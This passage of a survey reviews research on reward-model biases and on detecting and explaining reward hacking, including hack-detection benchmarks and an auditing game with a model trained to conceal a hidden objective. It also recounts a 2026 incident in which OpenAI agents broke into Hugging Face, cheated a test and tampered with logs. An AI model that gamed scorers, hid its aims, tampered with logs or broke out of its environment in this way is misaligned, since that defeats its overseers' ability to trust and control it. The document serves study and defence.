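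He and colleagues also used the results of these tests to train explainer models. They first trained small language models to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. Each model then wrote several explanations for each of about 4,000 pairs of replies, and further training made explanations more likely if they passed both tests and less likely if they did not. The table shows how often explanations passed both tests on new pairs, with ranges covering three explainer models of 4 to 12 billion parameters.

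| Target reward model | GPT-4o | Explainers that imitate GPT-4o | After training on test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 35.6% | 31.8–33.0% | 44.4–48.4% |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | 35.0% | 25.5–27.7% | 38.0–41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1% | 35.9–39.9% | 42.9–45.3% |

GPT-4o's explanations therefore failed at least one of the two tests more than 60% of the time, and even the trained explainers' explanations did so more than half the time. The tests are lenient, since a change of any size in the right direction counts. If edits moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of explanations would pass both tests.

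Part of the trained explainers' improvement may come from reading the replies more carefully. Before the edits, another language model checks that the behaviour is present in the higher-scored reply and weak or absent in the lower-scored one. The published percentages correspond to counts out of roughly 900, the total number of explanations, so explanations that failed this check probably count as failures. A separate judge also rated the trained explainers better at describing real differences between the replies. An explainer could get better at this without learning anything about what the reward model rewards.

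He and colleagues next used the explanations to look for biases. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human preference for that pair of replies. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered what remained. For RM-Mistral-7B, this process found six biases from 50 pairs: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, covering more than the user asked, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. Counting the last as a bias is debatable, because a stated range of 80–90% confidence is a fault if the model made it up but a merit if it is accurate.

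To remove the biases from the reward model, GPT-4o was used to add them to replies that people had rejected. The reward model was then trained on pairs containing these edited replies, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary preference data. A control model was trained on the same total amount of data, all of it ordinary. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features.

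| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary data only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
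| Skywork-V2-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

Judging by the control, more than half of each gain on RewardHackBench came from ordinary data. The targeted pairs made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench for the two older models, but added almost nothing for Skywork, which was already the best of the three. On JudgeBench, which measures general ability, the models trained on the targeted pairs scored within about 1.7 points of the originals.

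### Naming what should matter instead

Any bias that these methods miss stays in the reward model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) presents Crome, a Google DeepMind method that starts from the qualities that should matter instead of a list of shortcuts. A language model names these qualities, such as accuracy and relevance, and training teaches the reward model to respond to them and ignore the rest.

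The method starts from a causal diagram. A question Q and an answer A determine the answer's true quality R*, but only through the answer's causal attributes C(A):

R* = f(Q, C(A)).

Spurious attributes SP(A), such as length and formatting, have no arrow to R*. They may still correlate with quality in the training data, for instance because careful writers tend to format their answers well. There may be many such attributes, and nobody has to know what they are.

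Gemini 2.0 Flash names the causal attributes and writes two kinds of training pair. In a *causal pair*, it makes an answer better or worse on one named attribute, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. For a question about why leaves change colour, it might replace a correct statement about chlorophyll with a false one. In a *neutral pair*, two answers appear under an unrelated question, such as how to reset a router. Neither answer is any use there, so the reward model learns to score them equally. With Δ as the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ), the penalty for a neutral pair is

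−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

This is smallest when the scores are equal (0.69) and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench2. RRM is an older method that also adds comparisons involving unrelated prompts. The last four columns show Crome's advantage over RRM in percentage points.

| Base model | Standard | RRM | Crome | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Hard chat |
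|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% | +10.9 | +1.4 | −0.9 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% | +6.5 | +6.1 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% | +9.9 | +10.0 | −2.2 | +4.3 |

The pattern was similar for models that compare two replies directly instead of scoring each one separately. For these models, the largest gain over RRM was from 82.5% to 87.8%. Crome helped most with safety and reasoning, where it is fairly easy to say what makes an answer good. It helped less with ordinary conversation, possibly because the qualities of a good chat reply are harder to list.

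Srivastava and colleagues also tested the models on reWordBench, which paraphrases the RewardBench examples or adds irrelevant text without changing which reply is better. With Gemma-2-9B, Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. The changes reduced Crome's accuracy almost as much as RRM's (19.8% compared with 21.5%), so most of Crome's lead on reWordBench reflects its higher accuracy on the unchanged examples, not greater resistance to the changes.

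### If the list of causes is incomplete

The diagram assumes that the named attributes include everything that determines quality. If Gemini does not name humour as an attribute of a good joke, no causal pair will train the reward model to value it. Neutral pairs that put the answers under an unrelated question do little extra harm, because even a funny joke does not answer a question about a router. Srivastava and colleagues also tried a riskier kind of neutral pair, in which the worse answer is rewritten to match the better one on every named attribute and the two are labelled as equal. If the better joke is still funnier, the reward model learns that humour does not matter. This variant had the best results on reWordBench, while the variant with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

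The opposite mistake is to list something spurious, such as a professional tone. Crome would then train the reward model to respond to it. A good list may not require the best language model, though. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B in place of Gemini, Crome still beat RRM by 2.6 points on RewardBench and 3.2 on reWordBench.

Even with a complete list, a reward model can still learn to favor length. Making an answer more thorough usually makes it longer, so a causal pair on thoroughness also rewards length. Putting the same pair under an unrelated question teaches the model to ignore length only in that setting. A model that rewards length only when an answer is relevant would fit both kinds of pair. As with the birds and their backgrounds, the data don't determine which of two rules the model learns, in this case rewarding thoroughness or rewarding length in relevant answers.

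Srivastava and colleagues prove that an idealised version of Crome recovers the true causes with an error that grows only slowly with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. The thoroughness example violates the second assumption, and the researchers acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that such effects occur.

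### Known biases in leading reward models

Developers have known about length bias and flattery for years, and many have tried to correct them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including Skywork-V2-8B, and found that all still had biases involving length, confidence, agreement with the user and the position of the answer.

The test for length used mathematics problems with three answers each: a concise correct one, a wordy correct one and an incorrect one about as long as the concise one. A reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. An older model based on DeBERTa preferred the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose makers had selected the training data to remove a preference for length, had the opposite bias and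 sometimes preferred the incorrect answer because the correct one was long.

Hedging also lowered answers' scores. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. To test for flattery, Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time (31% for Skywork-V2-8B).

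The reward models' scores also correlated weakly with how closely a reply resembled the writing of particular language models. The average correlation was about 0.1, but for some pairings of reward model and language model it reached 0.2 to 0.4. A person reading the replies would struggle to name this feature, let alone judge it.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases from inside the models. They took the average internal activity for replies with a feature, such as hedging, and subtracted the average for replies without it. This gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. They removed the matching part of each new reply's activity h:

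h′ = h − α(p·h)p,

where α sets the strength. This is similar to switching off a feature in SHIFT, but it needs no autoencoder and the researchers choose the feature in advance.

The method worked for simple biases. It narrowed the gap between concise and wordy answers and reduced the penalty for hedging, while average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell by at most 0.8 points. The right strength (α) varied between models. Fein and colleagues measured how well a reward model's preferred confidence label ("low", "medium" or "high") matched whether it could answer the question. For one Skywork model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For Skywork-V2-8B, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1.

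Removing the direction for agreement did not work for flattery, because it made the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right as well as those who were wrong. A judge can easily tell that a wrong suggestion from the user should not raise the score, but the bias is hard to remove when the network represents deserved and undeserved agreement in much the same way.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

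A chatbot that can no longer gain reward by writing more may learn another way to gain it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this *reward bias substitution*, in a paper of the same name. They trained a small Llama chatbot to maximize its Skywork-V2-8B score minus a penalty for each token. The table compares results without the penalty and with the strongest penalty, each averaged over four runs.

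| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the training pressure moved from length to confidence, which reward models tend to score highly.

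The penalty could also have had this effect more directly. Hedges add words, so a penalty on every token encourages the chatbot to drop them, regardless of how the reward model scores confidence. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact. Training with the length penalty alone would help to separate these explanations. The result is equally bad under either explanation for a developer who checks only that replies have become shorter.

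Checking the corrected reward model on a fixed set of replies would not reveal the problem. In the invented example below, a chatbot writes three kinds of reply, and the correction removes exactly the reward for length.

| Reply | Share before training | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, hedged, correct | 45% | 1 | 1 |
| Long, hedged, correct | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Short, confident, wrong | 10% | 2 | 2 |

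Reward training usually also keeps a chatbot close to its starting point. In the ideal case, each kind of reply ends up with a share proportional to

(share before training) × e^(score/β),

where a larger β keeps the chatbot closer to where it began. With β = 1, training on the original scores leaves 7% wrong answers. Training on the corrected scores leaves 23%, because long correct replies no longer crowd out the confident wrong ones. A second chatbot that started with only 0.1% wrong answers would end up with less than 0.3% either way. The reward model and its test results are the same for both chatbots, but the correction harms only the first one noticeably.

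Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. Depending on the chatbot, the same correction, with identical results on a fixed test set, can succeed, succeed with side effects, shift the bias to another feature or remove something useful. Researchers could not tell these outcomes apart even if they knew the true quality of every test reply. They can do so by measuring what the chatbots produce after training, if they also track the other features that might change.

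Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on removing biases from reward models. None reported enough to rule out substitution, in which another bias replaces the one removed. Twelve showed that the final replies had improved but did not measure a stated list of other biases. The researchers recommend trying a corrected reward model with at least two different chatbots and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as accuracy.

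They also re-tested an earlier length correction on five reward models. It cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled replies to all prompts. But a chatbot's training compares replies to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four leading reward models all penalised length after the correction, and for three of them this negative correlation was stronger than the original one.

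### Removing several biases together

If pressure moves from one bias to the next, an obvious response is to correct several at once. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this by editing only the last layer of a reward model, which turns the model's internal activity into a score. It prepares a correction for each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, flattery and emoji. For a new dataset, it estimates which attributes influence the scores most and combines up to four corrections.

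Across five reward models, the edits raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench and by 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench. The largest gain was on pairs where style conflicts with human preference. Average accuracy on these pairs rose 18 points, from 32.8% to 50.8%, about what guessing would give. The edits removed a misleading preference, but on average they did not enable the reward models to find the better reply on these pairs.

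Liu and colleagues also trained two chatbots, one with the original RM-Mistral-7B and one with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 rated their replies for quality (from 1 to 10), verbosity and flattery.

| Chatbot | Reward model | Quality | Verbosity | Flattery | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
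| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

This is the best evidence here that removal can work, because it comes from trained chatbots and covers more than one bias. Flattery and verbosity both fell without a loss of quality. But the comparison leaves out stated confidence and factual accuracy, the two measures that got worse under Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty. The method also relies on people to choose the seven attributes, and such a list would not have included triple spaces.

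## Explaining reward hacking in trained language models

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, without doing the intended task. A flaw in a reward model does harm only if another model learns to exploit it. To explain a case of reward hacking, an investigator has to study the trained model's behaviour as well as the scorer, because a list of the scorer's biases shows only which biases the model could have learned to exploit.

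In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some labelled eastbound, and asked for a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A program then checked whether the rule gave every train in the problem its correct label. Some models passed this check by listing the eastbound trains by name, without explaining why they were eastbound.

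Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and ran the check again to catch these lists. A rule about red cars still works after "train0" becomes "t1", but a list of names fails. This counterfactual edit needs no language model, but the researchers did need to know that the rule could depend on colours and could not depend on names.

The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, whose training had rewarded automatically checked answers, used the shortcut, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. GPT-5-mini used it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. The two groups of models differ in many other ways, so a training experiment is better evidence of the cause. Helff and colleagues trained one copy of a model with the original check and another with the renaming check, and only the first came to rely on the shortcut.

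GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list as a rule that named individual cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training had created pressure to conceal the shortcut. But the task required a rule, so the model may have been following the requested format. The renaming test shows that the answer depends on the names, but it cannot show why the model wrote the answer as a rule.

### What the investigator needs

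Few tasks have such a convenient test, so researchers often give a language model the record of a run and ask it whether the score was earned and, if not, which flaw the tested model used. *BenchShield* (2026) distinguishes what each kind of record shows. The transcript shows what the tested model tried, the grading code shows which attempts could have affected the score, and the outcome record shows whether any did. The environment's configuration shows whether the opportunity existed.

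In one of the paper's experiments, a language model saw the task, the transcript and the result, but no record of how the score was produced. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. Its accuracy was 36.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The sample was small, but a result this far below chance suggests that how suspicious a run looked was a poor guide to whether it had earned its score.

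Even complete records may not show what the task was for. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI agents halted training the moment they reached the target, or froze parts of the network. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, needed the contest's human maintainer to tell brittle tricks from legitimate optimisation. The maintainer was judging the plausibility of an action rather than a feature. Cutting computation is the point of such a contest, but it would be cheating in a task that required a full training run.

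### How often language models catch hacks

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined six public collections into a set of 5,021 transcripts, about half of which contain hacks. Six inexpensive language models estimated the probability that each transcript contained a hack. The table gives results for the five models that judged all six collections. The last column covers the two collections of long transcripts in which the model used tools.

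| Judge | Clean runs wrongly flagged | Accuracy on the other four collections | Accuracy on long tool-use transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2.2% | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3.5% | 96.1% | 80.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.4% | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2% | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 35.3% | 73.6% | 83.0% |

Scores on the other collections are high partly because the material is easy. In the largest collection, the prompt describes the exploitable scoring rule, such as scoring a recommendation letter partly on its number of positive words.

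Precision would also fall sharply if hacks were rare. Gemini's overall accuracy of 93.4% implies that it caught about 89% of the hacks. In 1,000 runs with 10 hacks, a judge with these error rates would raise about 9 correct alarms and 22 false ones, so its precision would be 29%.

A detector trained on examples can learn shortcuts of its own. Quan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice examples of hacking, and it separated new ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.999). On the ordinary transcripts, however, its AUC fell from 0.783 before this training to 0.492, no better than chance. It had evidently learned features of the multiple-choice examples that had little to do with hacking in general.

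*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, one of the two tool-use collections. It contains 517 programming transcripts, 249 of them clean. The main measure is the F1 score, averaged over the hacked and clean classes. GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Random guessing would score about 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks. Weaker models did much better in Quan and colleagues' test, which included the same transcripts, so the wording of the question and the threshold for raising an alarm probably affect the results a great deal.

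The judges' mistakes on TRACE were often about purpose. They excused some hacks because the user in the transcript had accepted the result or the agent had been open about what it did, and dismissed others as poor engineering. They were better at recognising mechanical hacks, such as changes to the tests, than hacks that depended on intent or context.

For HackBench, Li and colleagues asked models to find the exact commands that made up a hack. The benchmark has 169 transcripts of AI agents doing machine-learning research, with a median length of over a million characters. The median transcript has 264 commands, one of which belongs to a hack. Of the hacks, 41 occurred naturally, and a language model inserted the other 128.

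| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6% | 54.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% |

These are good results for such a sparse target, but every transcript contained a hack, so the test would not penalize a judge that always reported one. The figures do not show how often these models would accuse an agent that had not hacked.

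### The right date and the wrong cause

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a detector could find the moment when hacking began. In rubric-based training, a language model grades each reply against a list of criteria. The researchers planted a bias in the grader:

reward = ordinary grade + 0.5 × (1 if the reply has the chosen feature, otherwise 0).

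The features chosen to earn a bonus were particular words, a tone, a format or self-praise. In six of eight training runs, the small model learned to exploit the bonus, and its ordinary grade stalled or fell. Exploiting the bonus also damaged the model's abilities. It scored 36.1 on a health benchmark after training with the self-praise bonus, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus.

Features that accompanied good answers early in training led to hacking sooner. In one dataset, the odds of using the favoured words were slightly higher in successful replies than in unsuccessful ones (a ratio of 1.09), and hacking began around step 116. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53, and hacking began around step 478. The order was the same in the other dataset, though each dataset had only three hacked runs.

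The detection agent could see the prompts, replies and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It could also run its own code and compare replies from different stages of training. Its best version missed the reference date by 20 steps on average, compared with 46 for Claude Code, a general programming agent, using Claude Opus. A monitor that judged each stage separately detected only three of the six hacks, probably because a self-congratulating reply looks harmless unless it is seen as part of a trend. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure how often these methods raise false alarms.

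Claude Code could identify when hacking began and still explain it incorrectly. In the run that rewarded particular words, hacking plausibly began between steps 115 and 161. Claude Code put the start at step 151 with Opus and step 150 with Haiku. The explanation from Opus was overuse of the word "empower", while the one from Haiku was a drive for length. A developer who relied on the Haiku explanation would penalise long replies and leave the bonus for particular words in place. Replacing "empower" in some replies with other words, keeping their length the same, and grading them again would have shown which explanation was right.

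It is also possible to suppress hacking without explaining it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a small classifier on the reward model's internal activity. It estimates the probability A that a reply is genuinely good, while a second model learns to earn high rewards without alerting it. The chatbot then trains on

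reward × A^γ,

where γ sets the strictness. With γ = 1, a reply with a reward of 4 and A = 0.2 receives only 0.8. (The formula needs positive rewards, since it would shrink the penalty for a suspicious reply with a negative one.)

For Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the share of programming answers that gamed the tests from 56.9% to 18.4%, and the share that passed hidden tests rose slightly, from 37.1% to 38.4%. But the classifier is not a language model and its output includes no explanation, so a developer cannot use it to learn which flaw the chatbot exploited.

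### The auditing game

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game tested whether people could find the common cause of many odd behaviours. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is unsuitable. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these biases and trained it to conceal this aim.

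Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The model had an odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to trace this habit to the model's beliefs about reward models and identify over 90% of the biases.

| Team | Access | Hours until the key discovery | Total researcher-hours | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 | An internal feature for reward-model biases |
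| 2 | Model, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 | Odd behaviours, then a similar internal feature |
| 3 | Model and training data | 6 | 10 | Suspicious words in the model's replies, then a search of the data |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Over 14 | Over 70 | Not found |

Teams 2 and 3 wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as a private note about what not to mention, and let the model continue. Team 3 took search phrases, including "reward model", from hundreds of these continuations. All three successful teams eventually found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in their sample of the training data. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search by meaning could often have replaced the sparse autoencoder.

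The game shows that teams can discover such a motive, but real training data rarely contain documents that state it. The teams also differed in size and experience, so their times are a poor way to compare the tools.

Team 4 noticed plenty of strange behaviour, but listed fewer than 15% of the biases and never found the cause. It could not rule out that the developers had trained the model to show each quirk. Causal common sense is enough to recognise that chocolate does not belong in a recipe, but not to determine which of several possible motives led the model to add it.

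### From a behaviour to a motive

Here, a motive is an aim that would make the model behave consistently in many settings, including new ones. Marks and colleagues define an objective similarly. Two explanations of their model both fit everything it learned to do in training, so only its behavior in new situations can distinguish them.

| Situation | If it learned separate habits | If it does whatever it believes reward models like | What happened |
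|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 47 rewarded biases applies | Exploits it | Exploits it | Exploited it |
| One of the five unrewarded biases applies | No increase after training | Exploits it more after training | Exploited it more |
| A news article in the prompt mentions a new reward-model bias | Ignores it | Sometimes exploits it | Sometimes exploited it |
| The article attributes a bias to someone else, such as mathematicians | Ignores it | Exploits it less | Exploited it less |

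The last row is an important control because a model that had merely become suggestible would have followed both kinds of article equally. In another control, a model that had not read the invented documents exploited the biases much less.

Invented numbers show how much a good choice of situation matters. Suppose the habits explanation gives a 10% chance that a new bias will appear in a reply, while the other explanation gives 60%. If the bias appears in 9 of 20 replies, the evidence favours the second explanation by

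(0.6⁹ × 0.4¹¹) / (0.1⁹ × 0.9¹¹) ≈ 1,350 to 1.

Replies involving the 47 rewarded biases would leave the odds unchanged, like photographs in which bird and background always match.

Any fluent explanation can be tested by its predictions. Its author should first state how often the behaviour will occur in situations where rival explanations lead to different predictions, including some where the behaviour should disappear if the explanation is right. These predictions should then be more accurate than those of someone who has seen the model's past behaviour but not the explanation. He and colleagues' edit tests of GPT-4o's explanations showed that fluency does not guarantee accurate predictions.

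Two models can behave alike on familiar cases and differ on new ones. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the hidden-aim model from Llama 3.3 70B. Training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring replies produced a model that also exploited biases missing from those pairs, while training only on high-scoring replies did not. They also found an internal feature that was active on the invented documents and during several unrelated quirks, including needless decimal places and film recommendations. This suggests a shared mechanism, but the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects. Nobody ran an auditing game on the model, so it is unclear whether the feature would have led a team to the hidden aim.

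### Automated investigators

Language models have since taken over the auditors' role. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent from Anthropic with tools for conversation and data analysis. The agent solved the original auditing game 13% of the time under standard settings. The Llama version resists questioning better than the original, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports a 0% success rate for standard techniques on it.

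In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of targets. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only converse with the target. The most effective extra tool used a helper model to write many text fragments for the target to continue, and raised this to 58.0%. Tools for reading the target's internal activity helped less. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even by 2025 standards, so a current frontier model might do considerably better.

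Success depended heavily on how the target model had acquired its behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents that described the behaviour, but the tool helped little on models trained on example conversations. As in the auditing game, a motive or habit was easier to find when the training text had described it explicitly.

The scoring was lenient, since the investigator could make ten guesses per run and needed only one to match. A guess had to identify only the behaviour, not its cause, and every target had something to find. Anthropic later designed a blind game with three saboteur models and two benign ones, in which a human auditor worked with an automated agent. The benign models make it possible to count false accusations.

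### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI first said the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed instead to be learning how the scorer worked.

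A break-in fits either motive, but the order of events helps distinguish them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. This suggests that they expected the scorer to reject the cheat, because agents that lacked only the solutions would have had little reason to continue after finding it.

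The agents' own statements should be read with more caution. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, which left a large written record. But according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A stated reason is therefore better evidence when it matches what the agents did afterwards. With so many agents, there may also have been more than one motive.

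Both accounts assume that the agents were trying to get a high score. They differ on what the agents lacked, and therefore on what a developer should change. OpenAI could test the two accounts by repeating the exercise in a sealed copy of the environment, giving some agents the solutions and others a full description of the scorer. If METR's account is right, the description should reduce attempts to break out more than the solutions do.

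## How the judgments and their tests fail

Every method so far relies on a language model to guess which features are suspect, and most test the guess by editing inputs. Both the guess and the test can be wrong.

### Convincing candidates and real shortcuts

A candidate feature is a plausible shortcut if a language model would predict that the target model learns to use it. This is separate from whether the feature could legitimately matter to the task. The table gives an earlier result for each combination of plausibility and reliance.

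| | Target relies on it | Target hardly responds to it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible shortcut | Negation words, for BERT | Absolute words in both sentences, only one of them negative, for RoBERTa |
| Implausible shortcut | Three spaces between words, for the reward model Skywork-V2-8B | Fluency in French or German, for language models that screen résumés |

The RoBERTa result is a false alarm, because only BERT relied on the pattern, even though it looks like a textbook shortcut. A strong correlation makes such candidates even more convincing. One MultiNLI pattern had an odds ratio of 10.01, but Ravuru and Srivastava did not confirm it as a shortcut for either model, though their evidence was thin. A developer who skips the test may rebalance a dataset to remove a shortcut that the model does not have.

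A proposer omits shortcuts like the triple spaces that Wang and colleagues found. Omissions are harder to notice than false alarms because a report that omits a shortcut looks the same as a report on a model that doesn't have it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a proposer suggests 1,000 candidates, of which 5% are real shortcuts, and a judge classifies 80% of both kinds correctly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
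|---|---|---|---|
| Real shortcut | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Anything else | 190 | 760 | 950 |

Only 40 of the 230 flagged candidates, about 17%, are real. If half of all the candidates had been real, about 80% of those the same judge flagged would have been real. A judge's score on a balanced test set can therefore greatly overstate how useful it will be in a search where real shortcuts are rare.

People often reply that a fallible proposer or judge does little harm if every candidate is tested, which is largely true for false alarms. Suppose the target model ignores 160 of the 190 false alarms and relies on the other 30 for good reason. Suppose also that a test detects 90% of the features the model relies on and wrongly confirms 5% of those the model ignores. The test would confirm 36 of the 40 real shortcuts and only 8 of the 160 ignored features.

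But the test will also confirm 27 of the 30 legitimate features, so only about half of the 71 confirmed candidates are shortcuts. A larger experiment would not help, because the model does rely on those 27. The test also does not recover the ten real shortcuts that the judge rejected, or any that the proposer left off the list. Finally, the reply assumes that the edits change only what they are meant to change.

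### What the proposer gets to see

A proposer that sees only inputs has no evidence of how the target behaves. Ravuru and Srivastava gave their proposer sentences without labels, and Arcuschin and colleagues gave theirs 30 applications without the target's decisions. Such a proposer cannot mistake a coincidence in the target's answers for a pattern, but it has to rely on general knowledge of how models go wrong, so it tends to propose shortcuts that are already familiar.

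A small sample adds to the problem because it can miss rare features. If 2% of applications have some feature, the chance that none of 30 random ones has it is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Arcuschin and colleagues chose 30 varied applications, which probably helps, and their pipeline also accepts candidates from human experts.

An empty result, like UNMASK's for one category of RewardBench2, is also hard to interpret. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that the category may have no superficial patterns, or may have some that their code cannot express.

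Adding scores gives the proposer something to explain, but a difference between two replies usually has many possible explanations. GPT-4o's explanations passed both of He and colleagues' edit tests only 35% to 38% of the time. An older method by Jiang and colleagues, which chooses from a fixed list of attributes, passed both 19% to 23% of the time, so open-ended proposals seem worth having even when most are wrong. Scores don't help the proposer find features missing from the sample, such as the triple spaces.

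A proposer can also read the target's explanations, as BiasScope's does. These may directly identify the cause, but only if it appears in them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* placed hints in questions and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned them.

| Condition | Trials | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 1,908 | 20.7% |
| Model told that it is being monitored | 1,911 | 21.8% |
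| Model told to report hints | 1,969 | 100% |

When asked after ordinary trials whether they had noticed the hint, models said yes 99.4% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) concludes that a monitor reading the reasoning would miss most such influences. That may be too pessimistic, because a model could notice a hint, ignore it and have no reason to mention it. A model may also say yes because the question is leading. Still, an explanation's failure to mention a feature is poor evidence that the feature had no effect.

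### Errors in the edits

An edit that changes several things at once measures their combined effect. Language models often make such edits. For example, GPT-4o tends to correct spelling mistakes even when told to change only the tone. If spelling mistakes lower the target model's score, the test will attribute the effect of correcting them to the change in tone.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a correction that needs only a second rewrite. For a reply that has the attribute of interest, it works as follows:

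1. A language model rewrites the reply to remove the attribute.
2. The language model rewrites the result to put the attribute back.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the researcher subtracts the first score from the second.

For a reply that lacks the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. The researcher again compares only the two rewrites, subtracting the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it, and then averages the differences over all the replies.

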